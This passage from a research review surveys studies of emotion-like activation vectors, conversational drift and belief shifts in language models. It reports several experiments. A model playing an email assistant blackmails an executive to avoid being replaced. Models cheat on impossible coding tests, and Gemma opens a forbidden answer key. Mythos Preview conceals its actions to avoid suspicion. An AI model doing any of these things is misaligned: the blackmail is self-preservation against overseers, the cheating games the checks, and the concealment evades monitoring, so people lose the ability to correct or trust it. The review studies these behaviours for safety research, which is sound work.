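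Much of this structure may reflect only which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to recognize emotions in stories using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, ignoring their order. The original stories were not available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. The averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even when a story leaves out the word "desperate", its other words can apparently still indicate the emotion, for example by mentioning an arrest, a lost job and a departed wife.

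This weakens the case that successful decoding, or the arrangement of the vectors by valence and arousal, reveals anything deeper than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues had not expected the arrangement to show more than that and treat it as a sanity check. The Tylenol result is harder to explain by vocabulary, because whether 8,000 milligrams is dangerous depends on the drug. Barenholtz agrees that word averages cannot test such cases and says that the criticism does not apply to the steering results either.

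### Steering the model's preferences

The first steering experiment concerned the model's stated preferences among activities. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that produced a higher projection onto "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced a higher projection onto "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

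The researchers then split the activities into two halves and steered the model only at the words describing activities in one half. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, a strong push. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

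So the vectors can cause preferences as well as accompany them. However, the steering applied only to particular options, so it probably changed how favorably the model evaluated those options without changing its general disposition. A state that affects many behaviors at once should be detectable when the steering covers a whole task.

### Blackmail and cheating

In one set of experiments on misbehavior, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The released model rarely does so.

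Goldenberg and Gross report that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72% and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. They describe the first intervention as adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm". In its own summary, Anthropic treats the two vectors separately, saying that adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also attribute the 72% to desperation alone, so the 0% probably refers to added calm.

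Sofroniew and colleagues found that the effects of steering depended on the emotion. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if it had removed some hesitation. A moderate amount of "angry" also increased blackmail, while a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A strong push along almost any direction might disrupt a model's safety training, but if that were all that had happened, we would not expect one unpleasant emotion to encourage blackmail and another to restrain it.

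The other main experiment used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it wrote code that exploited a mathematical property shared by the test lists, which passed the tests without solving the general problem. The projection onto "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering toward "calm" reduced it.

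The tone of the reply did not reliably reveal this influence. When steered away from "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. It cheated about as often when steered toward "desperate", but its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also affect sycophancy.

Evidence from other models also suggests that steering along emotional directions affects behavior, but the size and sign of the effect vary. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment in the open model Gemma 4 31B. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering. It rose to 89% with added desperation and 91% with reduced calm, and fell to 82% with added calm. The conditions rank in the same order as in the Claude results, but the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

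In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control). Accuracy on logic, coding and mathematics was usually best at moderate settings and fell toward the extremes. Performance on a logic test varied 71% less when they steered randomly chosen features, so the choice of direction mattered. Unsafe answers were 53% less likely at moderately negative valence than at a neutral setting. Negative emotion therefore does not always make models less safe, even though desperation made Claude more willing to blackmail.

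### Whether the vectors represent emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that results like these may have little to do with emotion. A model might represent the kind of situation it is in, such as an agent running out of options under pressure, and continue the text the way such situations usually unfold. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would overlap with the model's representation of having few options left. Steering with that vector would then change behavior by shifting the model's representation of its situation.

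Much of the argument rests on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. In some of the Mythos Preview tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for the trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia", although perfectionism is not an emotion. Peiris suggests that both simply move the model into a situation that calls for care.

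Another example is less convincing. As the model tried to prove something unprovable, its projection onto "desperate" rose until it settled on a trivial workaround. Its projections onto the vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction without success odd if the vectors represent emotions. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem, because emotions depend on what someone believes about their situation.

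Peiris proposes comparing emotion vectors with sparse autoencoder features on the same episodes. Anthropic had studied cases where Mythos Preview hid its actions, including one in which it widened a confidence interval to avoid suspicion. For these cases, the system card reports sparse autoencoder features, including ones for concealment and strategic manipulation, but no emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were active, the structure that matters for this behavior would lie outside the emotions. A second comparison would check whether features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises. If they do, desperation may accompany the cheating without causing it.

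This criticism only partly weakens the steering evidence. The scenario was the same with and without steering, so the added vector must have changed the rate of blackmail, whatever it represents. Peiris also warns that steering toward calm may change only how a model writes, but in Claude it reduced both blackmail and cheating. It is still unclear whether "desperate" is the right name for the vector, and whether monitoring it would reveal other kinds of misbehavior. A broad variable for "few options left" could shift a model's dispositions just as an emotional one could.

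### How this differs from a mood

Steering holds an emotion vector at a high value for as long as the experimenter likes, but without steering, the values changed quickly. In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector's value rose while the model read the executive's anxious emails, rose again as it weighed its own options, and returned to normal when it went back to routine correspondence. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may then return to tracking Claude's own. The researchers call the vectors "local" for this reason.

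The projections can also change between a user's message and the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, including one from someone who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Projections at the colon right before the reply correlated more strongly with the reply's tone (0.87) than projections at the end of the user's message did (0.59). *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

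Yet the tone of earlier text can carry forward. In another experiment, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in exactly the same words. In early layers, the two versions differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the description of the party. In late layers, a small difference remained during the description, then grew large again just before the reply, where "happy" was much higher in the version with the good marriage.

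Attention makes this possible, since the model can look back at the word "hard" from any later position. A mood works differently. It continues after the event that caused it, affects unrelated matters and fades at its own pace. The simplest rule with these properties is a running average:

mood after this turn = λ × mood after the last turn + (1 − λ) × tone of this turn

With λ = 0.9, an upsetting turn still has about half its original effect seven turns later, even if the conversation has moved on. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with an added emotional variable that follows a similar update rule. After a hostile exchange, the agent's emotional tone persisted and then recovered. A version that calculated the emotion afresh each turn showed neither persistence nor recovery.

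Claude has no such added variable. An upsetting message can affect a reply fifty turns later if it is relevant to that reply, but may not affect even the next sentence if it is irrelevant there. This account explains the anniversary experiment better than a mood does, because the state of a marriage is relevant to a party celebrating it. To test for a mood, researchers could follow the same opening with an unrelated request, such as sorting a list or explaining a theorem.

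Studies of smaller models suggest that emotional tone may persist to some extent. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used probes on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and could detect the emotional tone of an opening message hundreds of tokens later, though the tone may not have affected what the models wrote. *Don't Ask* (2026) used probes to track states such as wellbeing over ten-turn conversations with eight models. The wellbeing reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first turn and the tenth. Most of that drop came between the first two turns, followed by a slower decline of 0.17 over the rest of the conversation.

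### Distress in Gemma under repeated rejection

Emotional tone can build up more steadily when every turn adds the same kind of pressure. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task and then rejected each answer. Some tasks were unsolvable number puzzles, and others were ordinary user requests. Most rejections were neutral, like "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 rated the distress expressed in every reply from 0 to 10, where 1 or 2 means a mild apology and 9 or 10 means an incoherent breakdown.

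Over eight turns on an impossible puzzle, Gemma 3 27B's average distress score rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of these conversations showed strong distress, meaning a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. On ordinary requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so a single rejection was not enough to produce strong distress.

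*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the procedure to 20 turns and told Gemma that it could end the conversation by writing a special marker. Frustration kept rising. When Gemma used the marker, the average turn was 11 on ordinary requests and between 12 and 13 on math puzzles. It never used the marker in conversations without rejections.

The tendency seems to come from how Google trained Gemma as an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had several models continue a reply from its first 20 tokens, which were still neutral in tone. Gemma's continuations showed strong distress 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the version without assistant training. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, never showed strong distress.

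Further training nearly removed the distress. The researchers first added reassuring sentences to the prompts, which lowered the distress scores but still left 10.5% of replies at 5 or above. They then paired calm replies from these conversations with 280 distressed replies to the same questions. They used direct preference optimization to train Gemma to make the calm replies more likely relative to the distressed ones. Strongly distressed replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, though the training had used only number puzzles. Gemma's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

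Two results suggest that this training reduced the model's distress rather than teaching the model to hide it. Changing only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as changing all of them, while changing only layers 40 and later did not work. The retrained model's middle layers also showed less negative emotion, even when it processed very distressed text.

The retrained model was much less stable once a reply had become distressed. Soligo and colleagues took very distressed replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had models continue from there. The retrained Gemma continued with strong distress 38% of the time. The model had not written the text it was continuing, so the words in the context were enough to produce more distress, as carryover would predict.

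But the distress can disappear quickly when the user changes the subject. Jhaveri and colleagues repeated the rejections with Gemma 3 27B and ended every conversation with the same neutral message. Frustration rose turn by turn, then dropped to nearly zero in the reply to that message, although the earlier apologies were still in the context. This matches the finding on the Assistant Axis that the latest message matters most. On a standard mood questionnaire, Gemma still reported more negative emotion than after a conversation without rejections. That might reflect a lasting state, or Gemma may have based its answers on the transcript.

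The same researchers tested whether rejection affects more than tone. After seven rejections or seven neutral replies, they gave Gemma a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or by opening a forbidden answer key. Gemma misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% of the time after neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the answer key, which Gemma opened 38 percentage points more often after rejections.

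Probe readings for frustration and desperation, taken just before the opportunity to misbehave, helped predict misbehavior even after the researchers accounted for the number of rejections. Each standard deviation increase in either reading raised the odds of misbehavior by about 31%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. Visible frustration in the reply did not predict misbehavior. So a projection that changes over a conversation can help predict later behavior even when the tone of the text does not.

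It is less clear that the internal state caused the rule-breaking. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma toward desperation without any rejections, misbehavior fell slightly, by about as much as when they steered it along a random direction. They regard this as weak evidence against a causal role because their steering was mild. Gemma sometimes wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches and so would read the answer key. This fits desperation and Peiris's account of an agent with few options left equally well.

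The pattern also depends on the model. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways to provoke the same frustration in Gemma 4 and failed. They note that some of Anthropic's newer models show occasional bursts of it.

### The comparison with human emotions

Goldenberg and Gross accept that steering with the vectors changes the model's behavior, but doubt that this shows anything like an emotion. In people, the same emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, because the brain constructs it each time from the person's interpretation of the situation. A single consistent vector for fear looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear". Their objection applies to the decoding results, as Barenholtz's does, and concerns what to call the vectors.

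Goldenberg and Gross also object that nothing in the model reorganizes its processing as fear does in a person. The Mythos Preview experiments partly answer this objection. Peiris reports that steering with emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before acting and how often it acted destructively. Writing less reasoning before a decision is a reasonable counterpart to a frightened person's faster decisions. But the experimenters imposed that change, and it would have to arise and last without them to meet Goldenberg and Gross's standard.

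Gemma's distress arises without steering, but its effects seem narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues found that the rejections that made Gemma more likely to open the answer key did not make it worse at correcting errors in arithmetic solutions.

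## How accumulated examples and steering add up to a sudden change

Some of these shifts built up over several turns, and others appeared almost at once. One process could produce both patterns if an underlying quantity changed steadily while visible behavior changed only near a threshold. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose a formula for such a process in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief that it should answer as a particular character. Examples in the context add evidence for that character, and steering changes the starting odds. The formula predicts the average behavior of several models very well, though mostly for yes/no answers to scripted questions.

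### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief in light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Let *c* be the new character, *c*′ the alternative (any behavior that doesn't fit the character) and *x* the context. Then

*p*(*c* given *x*) ÷ *p*(*c*′ given *x*) = [*p*(*c*) ÷ *p*(*c*′)] × [*p*(*x* given *c*) ÷ *p*(*x* given *c*′)]

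The left side is the odds after the model has read the context. The first bracket is the prior odds, before any evidence, and the second is how much better the context fits the new character than the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = log prior odds + log of the evidence ratio

Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and the general conversion is probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log odds)).

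Bigelow and colleagues assume that a character's log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of earlier answers that do not fit it. If the context contains *N* answers that all fit the new character *c* and not *c*′, the evidence for *c* over *c*′ should therefore grow in proportion to *N*. But earlier studies had found that each additional example matters less than the one before, so the researchers multiply the total, γ · *N*, by *N*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, which leaves γ · *N*^(1−α). They include this discount to match how models behave. Bayes' rule does not require it, because an ideal reasoner would give the hundredth independent answer as much weight as the first.

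For steering, they assume that the character corresponds to a direction *d* in the activations, and that a probe can read the log odds off an activation *v* as *w* · *v* plus a constant. Steering adds *m* · *d* to *v*, which raises the log odds by *m* × (*w* · *d*), whatever the text was. Writing *a* for *w* · *d*, the contribution is *a* · *m*. Because it is the same for every text, they treat it as a change in the prior odds. The complete formula is

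log odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

- *b* is the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is strongly negative for a character that training has made unlikely.
- *m* is the steering strength, positive toward the character and negative away from it, and *a* is the effect of one unit of steering.
- *N* is the number of examples, γ is the weight they carry, and α is how quickly additional examples lose value.

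The researchers estimate *a*, *b*, γ and α from a model's answers. Setting the log odds to zero then gives the number of examples at which the new character becomes as likely as the alternative:

*N*\* = [−(*b* + *a* · *m*) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

### How steady accumulation can look like a switch

This example uses the invented values *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log odds without steering are −6 + √*N*. The table gives the probability of the new character without steering and with steering that raises or lowers the log odds by 2.

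| Examples | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with +2 | Probability with −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% | 88% |

The first 4 examples add as much to the log odds as the 28 examples from the 37th to the 64th. But the later 28 raise the probability by 38 percentage points, while the first 4 raise it by less than 2, which hardly anyone reading the replies would notice. After 9 examples, the log odds are halfway to the threshold, but the probability is still only 5%. Someone who saw only the replies would therefore conclude the change began much later than it did.

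How sudden the change looks also depends on how the software picks words. If it always picks the more probable answer, the model gives its usual answer after 35 examples and the new one after 37, although the new answer's probability has only risen from 48% to 52%. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the change is more gradual, and the rise from 12% to 88% takes 48 examples. A larger γ would make the change sharper. With γ = 3, the same rise would happen between about 2 and 7 examples.

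Steering moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16 or 64, depending on its sign. It has little visible effect when the character is very unlikely or almost certain, and a large effect in between. A small amount of steering could therefore seem harmless in a short test but change most replies after a long context.

Log odds also make it easier to compare steering results that start from different rates. In the blackmail tests, steering toward "desperate" raised Claude's blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, an increase of 2.2 in log odds. Gemma 4 started at 86%, so the same increase would have taken it to 98%, but it reached only 89%, an increase of 0.3. If the formula applies to this kind of behavior, the high starting rate does not fully explain the small effect in Gemma 4. However, the two experiments may have used different steering strengths.

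### How well the formula predicts real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small by current standards. They chose five characters that chat models normally avoid, three with traits such as narcissism and two with nihilistic views. For each character, they had 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. They put up to 128 of these questions in the context, each followed by the answer that fit the character. Then they asked a new question and recorded the probability the model gave to the fitting answer.

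The fitting answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the model could not do well by repeating the most common answer. It had to work out what the answers had in common and apply that to a new statement, which is closer to inferring a character than to simple carryover.

The researchers combined 25 context lengths with 29 steering strengths and averaged the results of 100 random sequences for each combination. They then fitted the formula's four adjustable numbers to the resulting 725 averages per character and model. To check the fit, they left out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities in Llama and Qwen, and 0.97 in Gemma.

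These correlations are high partly because many of the averages lie on a plateau near 100%, where prediction is easy. Predicting the halfway point is harder, and there the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. In both tests, the fit already included data from the same character at every context length, so the results show that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, but not that it can predict a shift in a long context from measurements in short ones, which would be more useful for anticipating drift.

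The formula also fits averages better than individual results, so the smooth curve, like the average drift along the Assistant Axis, may not describe any single conversation.

Bigelow and colleagues found similar patterns in other tests. The correlation was 0.96 when Llama had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial sentences, and 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science. It was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the characters after only a few examples. If larger models generally need fewer examples, a shift in a frontier model could be complete before anyone first measures it.

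The formula works only for moderate steering. With much stronger steering, the models' answers approached 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one other small model, Phi-4-mini, and in the models where it worked, it worked at only one or a few layers.

### What the additivity implies about an internal state

Because the two contributions add, one value of γ fits every steering strength. Steering therefore changed the model's starting point but not how much each example counted. Neuromodulators often act by changing gain, which would correspond to γ in the formula, whereas steering in these experiments worked more like lowering a threshold.

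The effects of examples and steering on the log odds add together, but this doesn't establish that both act on the same internal variable. A model's log odds between "yes" and "no" are the difference between two scores computed at its last layer. If examples and steering changed that difference through separate mechanisms, their effects would still add. The researchers also assumed that the belief in a character equals the probability of the answer that fits it, so they did not measure belief separately from behavior.

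One of their side experiments suggests that the direction separating two opposite answers depends on what came before in the context, much as Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality. They normally built a steering vector from single questions, by comparing activations for the fitting and the opposite answer. When they built it with one or more examples already in the context, its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped suddenly. The new vectors also had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length.

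### Scripted examples and ordinary conversation

These contexts were much simpler than a conversation. Every example supported the same character in the same format. The researchers supplied all the earlier answers, so the model never had to start adopting the character on its own, and no user reacted to what it wrote. The new question also closely resembled the earlier ones, so every example stayed relevant.

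In a real conversation, ordinary helpful replies usually come between the unusual ones. The derivation implies that these ordinary replies should reduce the evidence for the unusual behavior, but Bigelow and colleagues never mixed the two kinds. The formula also leaves out order and recency, so under it sixteen examples have the same effect whether they came just now or long ago.

This is hard to reconcile with how quickly some shifts reverse. One neutral message ended Gemma's frustration, and a few ordinary requests undid most of Qwen's role as an information broker. The formula could account for these reversals if γ depended on how relevant the earlier text is to the latest message, but it would be much less simple. As it stands, it probably describes repeated pressure of one kind better than a conversation that changes subject. Counting examples also leaves out the quality of an argument,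 which matters when a user tries to change what a model says it believes.

### A formula for when good output turns bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, developed another formula for the moment when a model's output changes from acceptable to harmful. The journal *Patterns* published their study on October 8, 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. They had derived an earlier version, for the most basic part of a language model, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). Their February 2026 preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, explains the mechanism in detail.

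The simplified model has one effective attention head and four kinds of content: a neutral prompt (A), good output (B), anything else (C) and bad output (D). For a question about the shape of the Earth, B would be "round" and D would be "flat". A vector represents each kind, and the vectors for B and D are each averaged over six phrases. At every step, attention forms a weighted average of the vectors in the conversation. The model then produces B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with that average, and the new output joins the conversation before the next step.

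In this scheme, good output can itself lead to bad output. This happens if B · D is larger than B · B, so that good content favors bad content over more of the same. That is possible because a dot product depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. If the prompt initially favors B, each good output uses up some of that lead, until D wins. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is

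*n*\* = [sum over all items P of (P · B − P · D) × exp(P · B ÷ *T*)] ÷ [(B · D − B · B) × exp(B · B ÷ *T*)]

rounded up to a whole number. The numerator is the lead of good over bad from the conversation so far, with each item P weighted by the attention it receives. The denominator is the amount of that lead that one good output uses up, and *T* is a constant that reflects how the model scales attention. If the numerator is negative, the model produces bad output immediately. If B · B is larger than B · D, good output reinforces itself and can continue indefinitely.

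Johnson and Huo illustrate this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and the conversation A, C, C, A. If *T* is 1 and C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward D, each A adds 0.151 to the lead and each C subtracts 0.141, leaving a lead of about 0.02. One good output uses up 0.152, so the second output is bad. If C is (−0.2, −0.2) instead, each C adds 0.102, the lead is 0.51, and the model produces four good outputs before a bad one. Unrelated material in the context can therefore delay the change or bring it forward.

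The tests in the preprint are much less demanding than those of Bigelow and colleagues. Johnson and Huo used six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, from 2019. "Bad" output included off-topic or degenerated text, which is common in models of that size. The formula correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, after the researchers set aside two that were too close to call. Over all 18 cases it was right 16 times, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right 13 times. The evidence for the more interesting prediction, a delayed change after a series of good outputs, therefore comes from only a few cases. The method also had trouble with negation, placing the correct sentence "The Earth is not flat" close to the bad content.

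The published version covers more models than the preprint. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports 18 correct predictions in 19 cases, across seven public models from three companies, and mentions supporting evidence from leading commercial chatbots. The preprint's evidence from commercial chatbots is a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. Johnson and Huo argue that details such as the variation between topics match their formula. But they could not calculate the formula's terms for ChatGPT-4o, and many other explanations would also predict that harm varies by topic.

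According to Europa Press, the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm all got undesirable answers in one order and acceptable answers in another. The formula above does not produce this effect directly, because its numerator is a sum, which is the same in any order. But a different order can lead to different replies, which then become part of the context. Order may also matter in versions that follow the model layer by layer, as *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) does for GPT-2.

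### Where the two accounts make different predictions

Both formulas place the change where two possible outputs score equally, that is, where the log odds are zero. In both, the text so far determines the scores, so neither requires a hidden state that persists apart from the context.

In Bigelow and colleagues' account, a long series of ordinary, acceptable replies is evidence for the model's usual character, so it should make a shift less likely. In Johnson and Huo's, the same series can bring a shift closer, provided that good content favors bad content over more good content. Researchers could test this by adding more and more acceptable replies to a context, with no examples of the unwanted behavior, and checking whether the probability of a bad answer rises.

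Repeated examples of the new behavior should also have different long-run effects under the two models. In the Bayesian formula, the log odds keep growing with *N*, but more and more slowly. Johnson and Huo's simplified model takes a weighted average of the context, and an average cannot go beyond the values that went into it, so the log odds should level off after enough repetition of the same content. When the probability of the new behavior is already near 100%, the two models cannot be told apart because both probability curves look flat. Steering against the behavior could reveal the difference by lowering the probability to a range where further growth would be visible.

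For current chat models, the Bayesian account has better support. It predicts probabilities across hundreds of conditions in models with up to 70 billion parameters, while Johnson and Huo mostly predict whether a change is immediate or delayed in models too small to hold a useful conversation. Their account does apply to text that a model writes freely, which yes/no questions leave out. As the Bayesian account would predict, three larger models stayed near their assistant character in the coding conversations of Lu and colleagues. This result doesn't rule out Johnson and Huo's account, because good output about code may simply make further good output more likely.

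## Conversations that change what a model says it believes and what its internal probes read

Arguments, documents and the model's own explanations in real conversations can also change the opinions a model states. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 changed its stated position on 55% of safety and moral questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Lampinen and colleagues looked for a similar change inside a model and found that their factuality probe inverted during some conversations, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. This inversion does not fit the idea of a slow, global state, because it affected the topic of the conversation far more than general science and, in one experiment, came and went from one message to the next.

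### Asking the same question before and after

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, let context build up, and then asked the question again. They measured the model's position in three ways:

- As a stated belief, when the model chose between a supporting and an opposing statement.
- As a degree of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- As an action, in a task where each option implied a position. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action reflected.

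In one moral dilemma, street artists want to perform in a public square but lack permits for amplified sound and projections. The model stated its belief by choosing between protecting free expression and enforcing the permit rules. Its action was what it decided to do when playing a city official. For some political questions, the model acted by using software tools. In one, it ran a border checkpoint, and denying entry to an applicant with missing documents counted as support for stricter immigration controls.

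The models built up context through four activities. In debates, two models took opposite sides on 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or evoking empathy. In the reading task, a model summarized up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Karl Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same works. After each of these last two tasks, the researchers asked the model about 51 political issues.

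The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
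| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how easily a model's opinions change in general, because the researchers chose questions on which the models already disagreed. Claude also refused many of the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it convince the other model that a request was harmful. Part of GPT-5's large change may therefore be a move toward caution.

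Reading moved the models' stated beliefs toward the politics of the text. Conservative works had a larger effect, probably because the models already leaned progressive and had more room to move the other way. The effect also varied a lot between works. Grok 4 changed 51% of its stated beliefs after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy program, but only 16% after Machiavelli's *The Prince*.

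AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a plain-language summary by Geng, at one point describes what the models read as training data, but their weights never changed. Geng also concludes that more capable models often shift more. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5 changed the most in debate and persuasion, but after research it changed fewer stated beliefs than any other model. All six models are now well behind the most advanced ones.

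### How much the length of the context mattered

Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to see whether the changes built up gradually. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds and then leveled off, while actions changed considerably more as the conversation went on. The results for reading were mixed across 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. More text generally produced more change with two conservative works, but with two progressive works the change came early or there was hardly any.

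Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text mattered. For six works and ten of the political questions, they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. The changes in stated belief mostly persisted, and they conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. If so, the shift is fairly broad, since a text can change a model's opinion on an issue even without its most relevant passages.

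The opposite test weakens this conclusion, because Grok 4 doesn't seem to have needed a long context. When it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, it changed its position as often as after the full text, 90% of the time for conservative works and 70% for progressive ones. DeepSeek's results were too small and uneven to settle the matter. Each condition had three works and ten questions, so a single changed answer moves the rate by about 3 percentage points.

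### Why statements and actions moved by different amounts

In debate, GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed their statements more often than their actions, while Claude did the opposite. After research, five of the six models changed their actions more often. The choice of persuasion technique significantly affected what GPT-5 and Claude said but not what they did.

Geng and colleagues suggest that stated beliefs reflect a model's internal representation of a claim, while actions also depend on the task's demands and on safety constraints. They did not examine internal representations, so this is a guess. The two tests also differed in how closely they resembled the debate. The question about stated beliefs was close to the debate's subject, so a model could answer it by staying consistent with its last few messages. The action task was less similar, which may be why the model's actions took more rounds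 to change.

A model's actions also don't reliably show what it believes. A model might turn away the applicant at the border because the documents are missing, whatever its view of immigration. In the performance dilemma, GPT-5-mini had to sort long answers full of conditions into "support" or "oppose", so a small change in the conditions could change the label. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, because a model does not always respond to the same question in the same way. This matters most where the changes are small, as they were after research.

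According to AIhub, an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices. That would be a problem for anyone who monitors an agent by asking about its views. But a difference between the percentage of statements that changed and the percentage of actions that changed does not show that a model is concealing anything, since the statements and actions may have concerned different questions.

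Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately after each activity, so it is also unclear how long they last.

### The margin score

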